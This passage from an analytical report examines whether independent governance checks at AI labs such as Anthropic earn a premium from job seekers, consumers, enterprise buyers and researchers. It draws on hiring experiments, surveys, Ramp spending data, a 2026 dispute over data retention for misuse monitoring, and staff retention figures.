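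The start-up offered no evidence of its good intentions, and any employer could have written the same few sentences. By Spence's reasoning, such a message should carry no information, but the applicants lowered their bids anyway. If AI researchers responded the same way, a lab could save on salaries by stating good intentions on its careers page, without appointing trustees.

Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, studied who applies for a job and how well they then work. They founded a real data-entry firm and emailed job details to 1,103 people who had answered its advertisements in 12 American cities. The emails offered either $11 or $15 an hour. Some also contained four extra sentences, which explained that the firm worked for charities and charged them only what the work cost. The share of people who applied was as follows:

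| Hourly pay | Without the social message | With the social message |
|---|---|---|
| $11 | 30.1% | 38.2% |
| $15 | 40.8% | 49.4% |

The message raised applications by about 24%, and the extra $4 an hour raised them by about 32%. The firm then hired 170 of the applicants for ten days. Hedblom and colleagues estimate that the people who applied after reading the message spent 15% less time on each image and were about 4% more accurate. At that rate, a company with more than 411 such workers could recover the cost of a $1 million annual program from better recruitment alone.

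That last figure depends on a detailed statistical model of 170 people counting potholes in street photographs. Applying for a job also takes little effort, so the experiment shows that a social message attracts interest but doesn't show that anyone would turn down a better offer because of it. A frontier researcher choosing between labs may have to give up a lot of money.

### Whether job seekers care about governance

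*Polarizing Corporations* (Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues, 2024) tested several kinds of good practice separately, which brings it closer to the question of checks on management than studies of donations and discounts for charities. Working with Catho, a large Brazilian job site, the researchers asked 1,206 job seekers to each rate 20 invented job postings. The participants knew the postings were invented, but also that Catho would use their ratings to suggest real jobs. Some postings mentioned the employer's environmental, social or governance (ESG) practices, and some displayed a certificate from an outside body.

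On average, an ESG signal raised a job's appeal as much as an extra 426 reais a month would, about 10% of the participants' average pay. But the sentences about governance had no significant average effect. They described policies on lobbying, bribery and whistleblowing, which are closer to ordinary good conduct than to a board that can overrule the founders. Only the environmental sentences and one of the three certificates, B Corp, clearly raised interest. B Corp is a private certificate for socially responsible companies, and a company can be a public benefit corporation without having it.

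Certificates as a group had almost twice the effect of the employer's own statements, which fits the evidence on outside verification from pollution control. However, the other two certificates had no clear effect individually, so an outsider's approval is probably not enough if job seekers don't care about what it covers.

In *Is ESG Making the Job Market More Polarized?*, Rauter (2025) reports that highly educated job seekers had the strongest preference for governance practices. Frontier AI researchers are nearly all highly educated, so the average across all job seekers may understate their interest. But ESG can also put off some of the people a lab wants to hire. In *ESG Is the Most Polarizing Nonwage Amenity*, Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues (2025) found that opinions about ESG varied more between social groups than opinions about any other benefit they tested, with the strongest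 support among educated, white and politically liberal people.

The two teams also disagree about why workers respond. In Burbano's first experiment, workers who took the donations as a sign that the company would treat them well asked for about 4 cents less than other workers who had read the same message. In Brazil, 92% of the written answers that the researchers could classify were about shared values, and 8% were about money or better working conditions. If Burbano is right, an outside check could help with recruitment because it makes good treatment more certain, but sincere founders can attract workers without an outside check if people mainly want an employer who shares their values.

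### Moral licensing

A company's social programs can also make its employees behave worse. List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, employed more than 1,500 workers and found that 24% more shirked when the company had a social program. They attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done something good allow themselves to do something bad.

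Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* describes an earlier version of the study, in which List and Momeni hired more than 3,000 people to transcribe images. They paid part of the wages in advance, so workers could easily take the money and do nothing, or falsely claim that an image was unreadable. Telling workers that the company would donate to UNICEF raised the number who cheated by 20% overall, and by 30% when the company described the donation as made on the workers' behalf.

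Hedblom and colleagues found almost the opposite. On days when their data-entry workers saw a reminder that the client was a charity, they took 24% less time on each image and 42% less time between images, with almost no loss of accuracy. The results may differ because Hedblom and colleagues' software tracked what workers did, while List and Momeni deliberately made cheating easy. Much of the work at an AI lab is hard to supervise, so moral licensing could be a danger there. It would also fit Thompson's account of how Anthropic's staff justify self-interested decisions.

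Chicago Booth also reports that Lea Cassar and Stephan Meier found workers were less impressed by a donation if the company had made it after market research showed a benefit to the business. Meier concludes that social responsibility doesn't work as a marketing tool, though List thinks people can regard it as authentic even when they know it raises profits. If Meier is right, labs that advertise their governance as good business may lose some of the benefit.

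### What AI users pay for

Recent experiments with AI users have mostly tested prices and the handling of data. For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Zou works at Profound, a company that helps brands track how AI assistants describe them. Each participant chose six times between two hypothetical subscriptions, which differed in price, whether people at the company reviewed conversations, whether the company trained models on those conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

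Users put the highest value, $11.20 a month, on keeping human reviewers out of their conversations. A lab that plans to win customers with an outside audit could therefore put them off if the auditors read real conversations. Testing the model in a laboratory should not bother anyone.

Zou also asked people to rank the assistants by how much they trusted them. Among those who ranked both, 59% put Claude above ChatGPT. But while 76% of Claude's users placed it in their top three, only 41% of people who had heard of it and didn't use it did so. Zou concludes that people learn to trust Claude by using it. Part of the gap is probably because people who already trust an assistant are more likely to try it.

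The answers from non-users are more informative about governance, since these people have only a company's reputation to go on. Google's Gemini did best among them, with 60% placing it in their top three, followed by ChatGPT at 54%. Google has no outside check, and Anthropic had publicized its trust for almost three years, so the result shows that the trust had not given Anthropic a better reputation than Google's among people who knew Claude only by name. Most consumers have presumably never heard of the trust, so the result doesn't show that they would ignore it if they had.

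Trust may bring in customers without allowing a lab to charge them more. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed more than 2,400 people about AI services for everyday life and work, and found that trust in AI predicted whether someone would pay anything, but not how much. A one-unit increase in trust multiplied the odds of paying a monthly fee by about 1.5, which would raise a 50% chance to 60%. The survey asked about AI in general, so a lab can't assume that trust in its own trustees would have the same effect.

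*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) reports a more encouraging experimental result for firm commitments. Participants could bid for a label that guaranteed no data leak would occur. Their average bid was close to the protection's monetary value to them, and those who used the personalized AI service tended to bid more than that. But the label removed all doubt, which the researchers accept many real labels could not do. In the signaling example, it corresponds to a promise that someone is certain to enforce, and no AI lab can offer that certainty about how it will test its next model.

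Buyers can also reward a commitment only if they can see it. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) tested this in an experimental market where sellers, like car mechanics, know better than buyers what the buyers need. The sellers could tell an AI model whose interests to pursue, and a small majority told it to give some weight to the buyer's. When buyers couldn't see these instructions, they approached such sellers no more often than sellers whose AI pursued only the seller's profit. Anthropic's customers were in a similar position until the company published its trust agreement in October 2026.

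Lee and Yang's registered plan for *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services* (2025) comes closest to testing how control over an AI provider affects consumers' choices. They planned to offer about 5,000 American adults a choice between AI assistants that differed in price, performance and provider. Half of the participants would also be able to choose a public-sector assistant. A preference for that option could reflect its ownership, but also people's views about government, privacy or subsidies.

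These experiments vary prices, data policies, instructions and types of provider, but not whether an outsider can overrule an AI company's executives, so none of them separates the effect of governance from that of reputation.

### What surveys show about outside oversight

In opinion polls, Americans favor independent oversight. Fathom's *AI Governance* found that they trusted independent experts and nonprofits to ensure safeguards for AI more than they trusted technology companies, federal agencies or elected officials. Fathom is a nonprofit that has promoted independent verification of AI, so it has a stake in that result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside audits, cites polling in which the public preferred evaluation by independent experts to both company self-assessment and direct government testing.

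However, when Just Capital (2026), a nonprofit that rates large companies, asked people to choose a particular overseer, it found no consensus. A federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration came first with 23%, followed by a coalition of AI industry leaders with 18% and an international board of industry experts with 13%, while 20% were not sure. Among people who use AI every day, 29% chose the industry coalition. The people most likely to pay for AI therefore seem more comfortable than others with letting the industry supervise itself.

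*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* reports that 2,000 American adults very strongly favored oversight of the most powerful AI systems. Respondents then chose between the US government, a foreign government, a private company, two kinds of partnership, and no oversight. The options did not include trustees inside a private company, and a person who wants a regulator may see a company's own trustees as a poor substitute. Brand surveys are no more specific about governance. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) measures whether people trust each AI brand "to do the right thing", but their answers could depend on the product, the news or the chief executive.

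Companies readily claim to have oversight, and customers can learn little from a claim that is so easy to make. Of 1,002 large companies that Just Capital examined, 26% disclosed that their board oversees AI, more than made any of the other eight disclosures on its list. Of those that disclosed board oversight, 119 disclosed nothing else about AI.

These polls sampled the general public, but a lab depends far more on the managers who buy AI for companies and on a few thousand researchers. The polls don't show how corporate buyers rank a supplier's governance against security, reliability, price and performance, or which labs researchers trust or would refuse to join. Consumer opinion is a poor substitute, partly because people who use an AI product at work often didn't choose it. In Zou's survey, an employer or school provided 72% of the paid plans for Microsoft's Copilot.

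A survey of corporate buyers would also need careful design. If it asked how important a supplier's governance is, most managers would probably call it important, as they would security, price and other factors. The answers would be more informative if managers had to trade these off against each other. It also matters who sponsors the survey, because cloud companies and investors in AI labs publish market research and gain if their own supplier looks trustworthy.

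### Why people overstate what they would pay

People often say they would pay for something and then don't. Burbano cites research showing that answers to hypothetical questions can differ from real choices, especially when the question is about helping others. Someone who tells a survey that they would pay extra for a responsible supplier can feel generous without spending any money.

Suppose 300 out of 1,000 customers tell a lab that they would pay $5 more a month if it had an independent board, but only 100 do. The lab expected an extra $1,500 a month and receives $500. If the board's delays cost it $800 a month in lost sales, the lab loses $300 a month instead of gaining the $700 implied by the survey answers.

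Like the asterisks on the Brussels stock exchange, a survey question can also draw attention to something that buyers normally overlook. A manager who reads that one supplier has an independent board and another doesn't will treat the difference as relevant, but the same manager might spend months choosing a real supplier without asking who elects its directors.

The experiments on workers are less vulnerable to this problem, though to different degrees. Burbano's freelancers made real bids and risked losing real work, and the people who applied to Hedblom and colleagues' firm wanted the job. The Brazilian job seekers had a reason to report honestly which jobs they liked, but none of them took a pay cut, so their 10% figure is better evidence that they prefer responsible employers than that they would give up that much pay to work for one. Zou's $11.20 comes from choices between hypothetical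 plans and may well be too high.

### An experiment on the value of an independent board

A choice experiment could measure how much the people who buy AI for companies value an independent board. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) used this method to compare ethical principles and describes it as more reliable than other ways of asking people what they want, because participants have to make trade-offs.

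Each buyer would see about ten pairs of offers from unnamed labs and choose one offer from each pair. The offers would vary independently in price, performance on the buyer's own tasks, security, reliability, the lab's safety record, and whether only executives could stop a model's release or an independent board could overrule them. Because a good safety record would appear equally often with and without such a board, researchers could estimate separately how each affects buyers' choices.

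Analysts would then estimate how much each feature adds to an offer's appeal. In the standard model, the probability that a buyer chooses offer A over offer B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B)),

where V is the total appeal of an offer. Suppose each extra dollar per user per month reduces V by 0.05, and an independent board adds 0.2. The board is then worth 0.2 / 0.05 = $4 per user per month. Between two offers that are otherwise identical, about 55% of buyers would choose the one with the board. To detect a preference that small reliably, researchers would need about 800 independent choices between such offers. Choices by the same person are not independent and the offers would differ in other ways too, so a real study would need several hundred buyers.

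This version applies the strict form of the attribution test. Hiding the safety record from half of the buyers would measure the value of any reputation that the board helps to create. If a board is worth $4 to buyers who can see the record and $10 to those who can't, the extra $6 reflects what buyers assume about the safety of a lab with a board. A lab would keep that $6 only as long as its record was hard to observe or turned out to be as good as buyers assumed.

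The experiment would also have to vary how it describes the board. In one experiment in *Understanding the Relationship Between Firms' AI Technology Innovation and Consumer Complaints* (2026), all participants read that a company gave priority to privacy, but only some read that it had also developed policies to protect it. Similarly, every lab in the new experiment could say that it puts safety first. Some would add that they have an independent board that executives can abolish, and others that they have one that can be abolished only with a state official's consent. If buyers paid the same for both boards, a careless lab could collect the premium with a board it planned to ignore.

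Survey answers would be more believable if respondents had real money at stake. *PRISM-X* (2026) asked people for the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI models, then selected one of the models at random. Bids could not affect the price of the selected model's subscription, so people had no reason to bid more or less than it was worth to them.

Researchers would have to deceive people to sell subscriptions from a lab with an imaginary board, but they could found a real business, as Hedblom and colleagues did. It could resell one existing model under two contracts, only one of which gave an outside panel the power to delay updates. The model and the seller's reputation would be the same under both, so any difference in what customers paid would be due to the panel. This would measure the value of a check on a reseller. Customers might pay more for a check on the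 lab itself, which has much more power to do harm.

The same approach would work for recruits. Researchers could ask machine-learning specialists to rate job offers that differ in salary, computing resources, research freedom and control of the board, then use the ratings to match the specialists with real openings, as Catho did. The sample should include people who already have offers from several labs, because they know what they would be giving up and labs compete hardest to hire them.

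## Enterprise customers: spending and switching

Payment records show which AI supplier a company actually chose, unlike answers to hypothetical questions. But the records don't show why, so researchers have to infer the reasons from timing, comparisons between suppliers, and what buyers ask for.

### Who collects the figures

The most detailed public figures come from Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software to American businesses. Its economist, Ara Kharazian, reports each month what share of its customers pay each AI supplier. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) found that 44.8% paid Anthropic in October 2026, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceX's AI division.

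Ramp's index counts any payment during the month, as Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026*, so a $20 subscription raises a lab's share as much as a $20 million contract. According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, Ramp's customers lean toward technology companies, and the index misses large enterprises that use other expense tools. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) adds that the index probably undercounts Google, because many businesses get its Gemini models with their office software. Ramp gains publicity from the index and sells tools for controlling such spending, but neither gives it an obvious reason to favor one lab.

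Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The figure comes from Anthropic's share prospectus, which was published to sell stock, but the company can be sued if the prospectus is wrong. Outsiders rely on estimates and leaks for OpenAI's revenue. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts it at an annual rate of over $40 billion in August, or a little over $10 billion a quarter.

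Survey data from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, put Anthropic ahead among business customers. Kahn reported that OpenAI disputes these numbers and points to its more than one million business customers.

Among Ramp's businesses, 1% provide about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Kharazian found that these are largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Two unnamed customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to 许's *AI交易裂缝扩大*, a Chinese report that cites the prospectus. If thousands of smaller customers chose Anthropic because they trusted it, the effect would hardly show in its revenue.

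### A steep rise and a slow summer

The share of Ramp's businesses that paid Anthropic rose from 14.3% in October 2025 to 34.4% by April 2026. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported that Anthropic had passed OpenAI, at 32.3%, for the first time.

Both labs' reported shares then jumped by nearly seven points in May, to about 41% and 39%. OpenAI had been losing customers a month earlier, so a change in Ramp's sample or method probably explains much of the jump. The figures before and after it are therefore not strictly comparable. Anthropic's share has since risen slowly, to 43.5% in July (Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*) and 43.8% in August (Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*).

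Anthropic's revenue growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Part of that drop occurred because revenue was already higher, so the same dollar increase would be a smaller percentage. But the dollar increase also fell, from about $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52%, so they account for only a small part of the slowdown.

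Meanwhile, business spending on OpenAI was growing faster. According to KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, Kharazian reported on August 20 that spending on OpenAI had grown 82% since the previous quarter, against 76% for Anthropic. Kharazian attributed the difference to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, launched in July, and to the price and data rules of Anthropic's top model, Fable 5. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic's models had fallen behind in practical quality, and mentions claims that businesses use less AI in the third quarter anyway.

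### Coding, price and distribution

In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department, so coding ability is the obvious explanation for Anthropic's rise. In an example from Kahn, the design software company Figma had built many of its early AI features on OpenAI's models, but it chose Claude for a product that turns written instructions into working apps because Claude's code was consistently better than Figma expected from a model.

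Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had used only OpenAI's models in its Copilot office assistant, but it switched to Claude for spreadsheets and presentations because Claude handled them better. The difference in quality must have mattered a good deal, since Microsoft had a financial reason to stay with OpenAI.

Wide distribution and an early focus on businesses also helped Anthropic. Customers can buy Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and Axios attributed Anthropic's lead in June 2026 largely to that focus. A company whose founders held all the votes could have made the same choices.

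Price explains the slowdown better than it explains the rise. In February, OpenAI's coding tool was cheaper than Anthropic's and about as good, Kharazian wrote in Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*. Yet about 70% of first-time business buyers choosing between the two labs chose Anthropic, which lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone who wanted to pay. Kharazian suggested that Claude had become fashionable, partly because of a backlash against OpenAI's agreement with the Defense Department.

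This is some of the best evidence that a lab's public standing can win business customers even when a rival is cheaper. Developers may also have noticed differences in quality that the benchmarks didn't show. The trust seems an unlikely cause, as it does for Claude's rise up Apple's download chart at around the same time.

By the summer, buyers were watching their costs more closely. Fortune (2026) reported that the price American businesses paid per million tokens (the fragments of text that labs charge for) had fallen 41% since March. The heaviest spenders also cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. In the autumn, Anthropic's customers paid 83 cents per million tokens and OpenAI's paid 45 cents, according to the price indexes that 许 cites.

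Customers can change suppliers easily. Ramp found that 52% of businesses that use Anthropic or OpenAI use both, and that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier. It lists policy stances, product updates and billing changes among the things that have turned customers against one lab or the other. By Glaeser and Shleifer's reasoning, customers who can leave this easily have less need for trustees.

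Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* shows that in March Anthropic led OpenAI by more among information companies, which are mostly software businesses (63% to 54%), than in finance (52% to 46%). Anthropic also led narrowly in professional services, while OpenAI led in every other sector, presumably including health care. If outside checks appealed most to regulated industries, Anthropic should have done especially well in finance and health care. The three sectors where it led were the ones that used AI most, which suggests that experienced users preferred Claude whether or not they were regulated.

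Some observers think talking about safety may put buyers off. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) points out that airlines have kept safety out of their advertising since the 1930s because it makes people think of crashes. This argument applies better to consumers than to banks, whose security teams assess risks as part of their job.

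### Model releases and governance events

Anthropic's share should rise after its outside check becomes stronger or better known if customers reward governance, and after good releases if they mainly reward products. The table compares monthly changes in Anthropic's share of Ramp's businesses with the events just before them.

| Month | Change in share (percentage points) | Events during or just before the month |
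|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | +3.6 | Anthropic launched Claude Code, its coding tool |
| October 2025 | +2.1 | Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| February 2026 | +4.9 | Anthropic released two models and dropped its promise to pause; the trust gained the right to a board majority |
| March 2026 | +6.3 | The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| April 2026 | +3.8 | Anthropic announced that the trust's directors were a majority |
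| July 2026 | +1.1 | OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, and Anthropic launched Opus 5 |
| September 2026 | about −0.1 | Anthropic released Fable 5.1, cut a price and eased its data rules |
| October 2026 | +1.1 | Anthropic published the trust agreement |

The two months from 2025 fit the product explanation well. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* shows that Anthropic's share doubled to 7% in the month after Claude Code appeared. In September 2025 the share rose by only 0.1 points, according to Ramp's *Are we in an AI bubble?* (2025). It rose by 2.1 points in October, after Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September. But good models don't always bring new customers. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 as its most capable public model, and its share barely moved over the summer.

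Data from February 2026 can't isolate the trust's effect on customers, because the trust gained power, the company weakened its best-known safety promise and new models came out in the same month. Few customers could have known about the trust's majority before Anthropic announced it in April, and April's gain was smaller than February's or March's. The trust lost that majority in late May, shortly before growth slowed, but few people outside the company seem to have noticed the vacancy until October, which makes a connection doubtful.

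March provides the strongest support for the idea that reputation matters. Anthropic gained more customers than in any earlier month on record, just as the government labeled it a security risk. Kharazian concluded that the government's threat had not deterred businesses. But February had also set a record, before the designation, so part of March's gain probably continued earlier growth.

The timing test can detect only large effects. Monthly changes ranged from roughly zero to more than six points, so the test would miss a governance effect of half a point. The October figures also cover only five days after Anthropic published its trust agreement. Large companies can take months to approve a supplier, so that period is too short to show how careful buyers responded.

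OpenAI also has an outside check, so switching between OpenAI and Anthropic is weak evidence of whether buyers prefer checked labs. A more useful comparison is with SpaceX's AI division, where Elon Musk holds a majority of the votes. Its share rose from less than 2% in February to 6.3% in October, when it gained more new customers among Ramp's businesses than any other lab. Kharazian attributes this to a good coding product and a popular AI agent, and compares it to Anthropic's rise. The lack of an outside check did not stop thousands of businesses from buying, although a small supplier can grow quickly from a low base.

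### The dispute over data retention

Customers can rarely react to one safety rule on its own. They nearly could in June 2026, when Anthropic began keeping all data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a related model with restricted access, for at least 30 days. Many businesses had contracts for zero data retention, under which an AI supplier does not store their prompts or the model's answers. The rule overrode those terms for both models.

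Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives the company's reasons for storing request data. A sophisticated attacker can spread a cyberattack across many sessions and accounts, so that each request looks harmless on its own. A system that discards each request after checking it cannot detect the pattern. Stored data can also reveal when someone is using credentials stolen from a customer.

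Many customers accepted this reasoning but still found the rule unworkable. A company that lets another party hold sensitive data may have to notify its customers and rewrite their contracts. Some industries also restrict who may read legal files or drug safety reports. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that the rule had brought safety monitoring close to potential government visibility. According to *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026), the day after the launch Microsoft told its employees not to use Fable 5 for work, although its cloud service was selling it.

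Accounts differ on who wanted the rule. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*, a Financial Times article, attributes it to the Trump administration, and Kharazian also blamed regulators. Anthropic says the decision was its own. The rule was part of the launch on June 9, before the government restricted access to the models later that month, which favors Anthropic's account. But officials could have asked for the rule privately, or insisted that Anthropic keep it afterwards. If they did, the episode shows the commercial harm from a government demand more than from a voluntary commitment.

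In August, OpenAI offered its customers stronger privacy terms. On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers, including several of the largest American banks. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, describes this as Anthropic backing away after pushback from businesses. The Stack stresses that customers still have to store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor.

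Under the new system, customers can keep the data in their own cloud account and encrypt it with their own keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of activity for signs of serious misuse and sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage.

The new arrangement is somewhat weaker as a safety measure. If the customer itself misuses the model, its own staff will receive the warning, and no human at Anthropic has to review it. Anthropic also let eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention until the safeguards were ready. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that the company had extended this option to Fable 5.2, released in November, and kept the 30-day rule as the default for everyone else. Customers using the option still face real-time filters, but Anthropic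 had argued that such filters would miss the most sophisticated attacks.

### What the rule cost and what it gained

Anthropic probably lost sales because of the retention rule, though nobody can say how many. In Ramp's data for July, businesses spent less on Fable than on two older Claude models, according to Willison. Opus 5, which came out on July 24, soon overtook Fable. Opus 5 was not subject to the retention rule and was also cheaper, so its success doesn't show which difference mattered. Fable had also lost time in June because of the government's restrictions.

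It is hard to tell from demand in September whether the rule had been holding customers back, because on the day Anthropic eased it, the company also released a better model and cut the price of reusing text that Claude had already processed by 75%, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. Anthropic's share of Ramp's businesses did not rise that month despite all three changes, but the share is a poor measure of the rule's effect because a bank that avoided Fable but paid for Opus was already counted as a customer.

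The dispute may also have had benefits. It gave Anthropic a reason to work closely with the security teams of a quarter of the Fortune 100. One customer wrote that the new safeguards would let it use AI in sensitive parts of the business for the first time. A warning about stolen credentials could also be useful even to a customer that had never wanted monitoring. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes the security chief of Wells Fargo, who said the bank helped shape the system because its industry needed it.

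Such endorsements warrant some caution because Anthropic chose which ones to publish. The payments company Stripe praised Anthropic's openness about retention in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a copy of Anthropic's June support page, and then praised the replacement policy in September. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, so Anthropic gained no obvious lead over its main rival.

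In the earlier bargaining example, a buyer with a rival offer worth 8 leaves a lab whose restricted product is worth 7. OpenAI's privacy terms put Anthropic in roughly that lab's position. The lab could have kept the buyer by dropping the restriction or by making the restricted product more valuable. The new safeguards are meant to do the latter. The rule therefore made Anthropic's product less valuable to buyers, and some of the benefit came from the work Anthropic did to make up for that.

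Anthropic's management was able to ease the rule after twelve weeks because it was not binding and no one outside the company had to consent. If trustees had been able to insist on the original rule, customers would have had more reason to believe in Anthropic's caution, but more of them might have left before the new system was ready. The episode is evidence about the business a company can lose through a safety rule, and only indirectly about what an outside check would add.

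### Terms that reward a board

The clearest evidence that companies pay for checked governance would be a contract, procurement rule or insurance policy whose terms depend on it. A customer could demand the right to leave without penalty if Anthropic abolished its trust. An insurer could charge a lab less to cover harm from its models if independent directors had to approve each release. Such terms would distinguish the value of the governance from the value of the model, because the same lab would get a worse deal without those checks.

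Inter Capital, an investment site, claims that the trust, Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation and its safety research have already made Claude the default choice in finance, law, defense and health care, where buyers screen suppliers for governance. But the site cites no contract or procurement rule, and it groups the trust with published research that any lab could produce. The claim also fits poorly with Ramp's finding that OpenAI led in most sectors in March.

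The negotiations over data retention better show what careful buyers ask for. One industry group wrote that eight of its members had worked out with Anthropic who would hold the data and the encryption keys, what automated systems could see, and when a person could look. Anthropic's announcement was about data, so it was unlikely to mention questions about the board. Still, these were large banks with unusual influence over a supplier, and they publicly praised protections they could operate themselves. A bank that holds the encryption keys can cut off access without having to persuade Anthropic's trustees to act.

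## Hiring, retention and resignations at AI labs

A lab needs its researchers, and they can also leave without its trustees' approval. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and several rich companies compete to hire them, so their moves might reveal which labs they trust. But like payment records, figures on these moves don't include people's reasons.

### Arrivals and departures

The newest figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. OpenAI hired 5.7 for each departure and Meta hired 3. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, hired about 12 for each departure in the second quarter of 2023, but about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

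Zeki used public information, compiled in August 2026, on 20,900 people at ten companies. It counted research scientists, machine-learning engineers and people in similar jobs, and left out managers, interns and non-technical staff. It may have missed people who say little about their work online, which would distort a ratio only if it missed arrivals and departures at different rates. DeepMind's latest figure needs more caution than the others, because it covers an unfinished quarter in which several of the lab's best-known scientists left.

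Growth is a bigger problem for the comparison. Suppose a lab starts the year with 100 researchers and 10 of them leave. If it only replaces them, its ratio of hires to departures is 1 to 1. If it also wants to grow by 27%, it has to hire 37 people, and its ratio is 3.7 to 1. The table repeats this calculation with Zeki's estimates of the annual growth in each lab's research and engineering staff.

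| Lab | Annual growth | Departures per 100 staff (assumed) | Hires needed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 27% | 10 | 37 | 3.7 to 1 |
| OpenAI | 97% | 10 | 107 | 10.7 to 1 |
| Anthropic | 152% | 10 | 162 | 16.2 to 1 |

Anthropic's ratio would therefore be more than four times DeepMind's even if researchers were equally likely to leave either lab. A lab's ratio is 1 + g/d, where g is its growth rate and d is the share of its staff who leave.

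The same formula gives an estimate of how many researchers left in 2025. Anthropic, with a ratio of 22 and growth of 152%, lost about 7 of every 100. OpenAI, with a ratio of 5.7 and growth of 97%, lost about 21. Both estimates are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years, but faster growth alone doesn't seem to explain Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

Growth also lowers the departure rate. When a lab more than doubles its staff in a year, most employees have been there for less than a year, and few people quit a job that soon. New employees at Anthropic have a further reason to stay, because they receive no stock in their first six months.

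### DeepMind's 78%

A better measure follows the same people over time, so new hires can't inflate it. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) did this with employees the labs had hired at least two years earlier. At Anthropic, 80% were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

The two-point gap between Anthropic and DeepMind means very little. Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 in one year, apparently 2023, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*. SignalFire's group must have joined by about that spring, so it probably contained around a hundred people, and two percentage points would be about two of them. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is harder to dismiss as chance.

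DeepMind had no independent board, and its parent company's founders hold a majority of the votes, yet it kept its staff almost as well as Anthropic did. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to fire the chief executive and used it during this period, but OpenAI had the worst retention of the three labs. If outside checks were an important reason to stay, OpenAI should have kept its staff better than DeepMind did.

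DeepMind also reportedly enforced noncompete clauses that barred some researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months while it kept paying them (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). These clauses make leaving less attractive. They may also hide departures for a while, because SignalFire relied on LinkedIn profiles, which researchers still on the payroll may not update. Meta's figure is even less comparable, since it covers the whole company, not just its AI lab.

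Most of SignalFire's Anthropic group also joined before the company publicly described its trust later in 2023. Some may have heard about the plans from colleagues, but the trust probably attracted few of them and could only have given the others a reason to stay.

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. The ratio for moves from DeepMind to Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1. SignalFire expected some of this, because Anthropic was a fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving staff. It credited the rest to researchers' autonomy, flexible work, clear career paths and Claude's popularity with developers, none of which requires an outside check.

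### Money, age and research

Stock doesn't explain why Anthropic kept its people better than OpenAI, because both labs could offer shares in a company that had not yet gone public. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that such stock was one attraction of the two labs. OpenAI had also reportedly offered some researchers retention bonuses of more than $2 million, plus $20 million or more in extra equity, to stop them joining a start-up run by one of its co-founders.

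Anthropic's leaders seem to worry that money attracts the wrong people. The company reportedly asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero (Fore 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). One candidate admitted they would not be happy. The answer is a weak signal in Spence's sense, because a candidate who cares only about money can easily give the right one. Some candidates pay coaches more than $4,000 to prepare for the company's interviews.

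The fall in Anthropic's market value may provide a better test of why researchers stay. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026 and closer to $1 trillion by the end of the month. If many researchers leave over the next year, they were probably staying for their equity. If they stay, the mission or the work will look more important, unless Anthropic gives them more stock.

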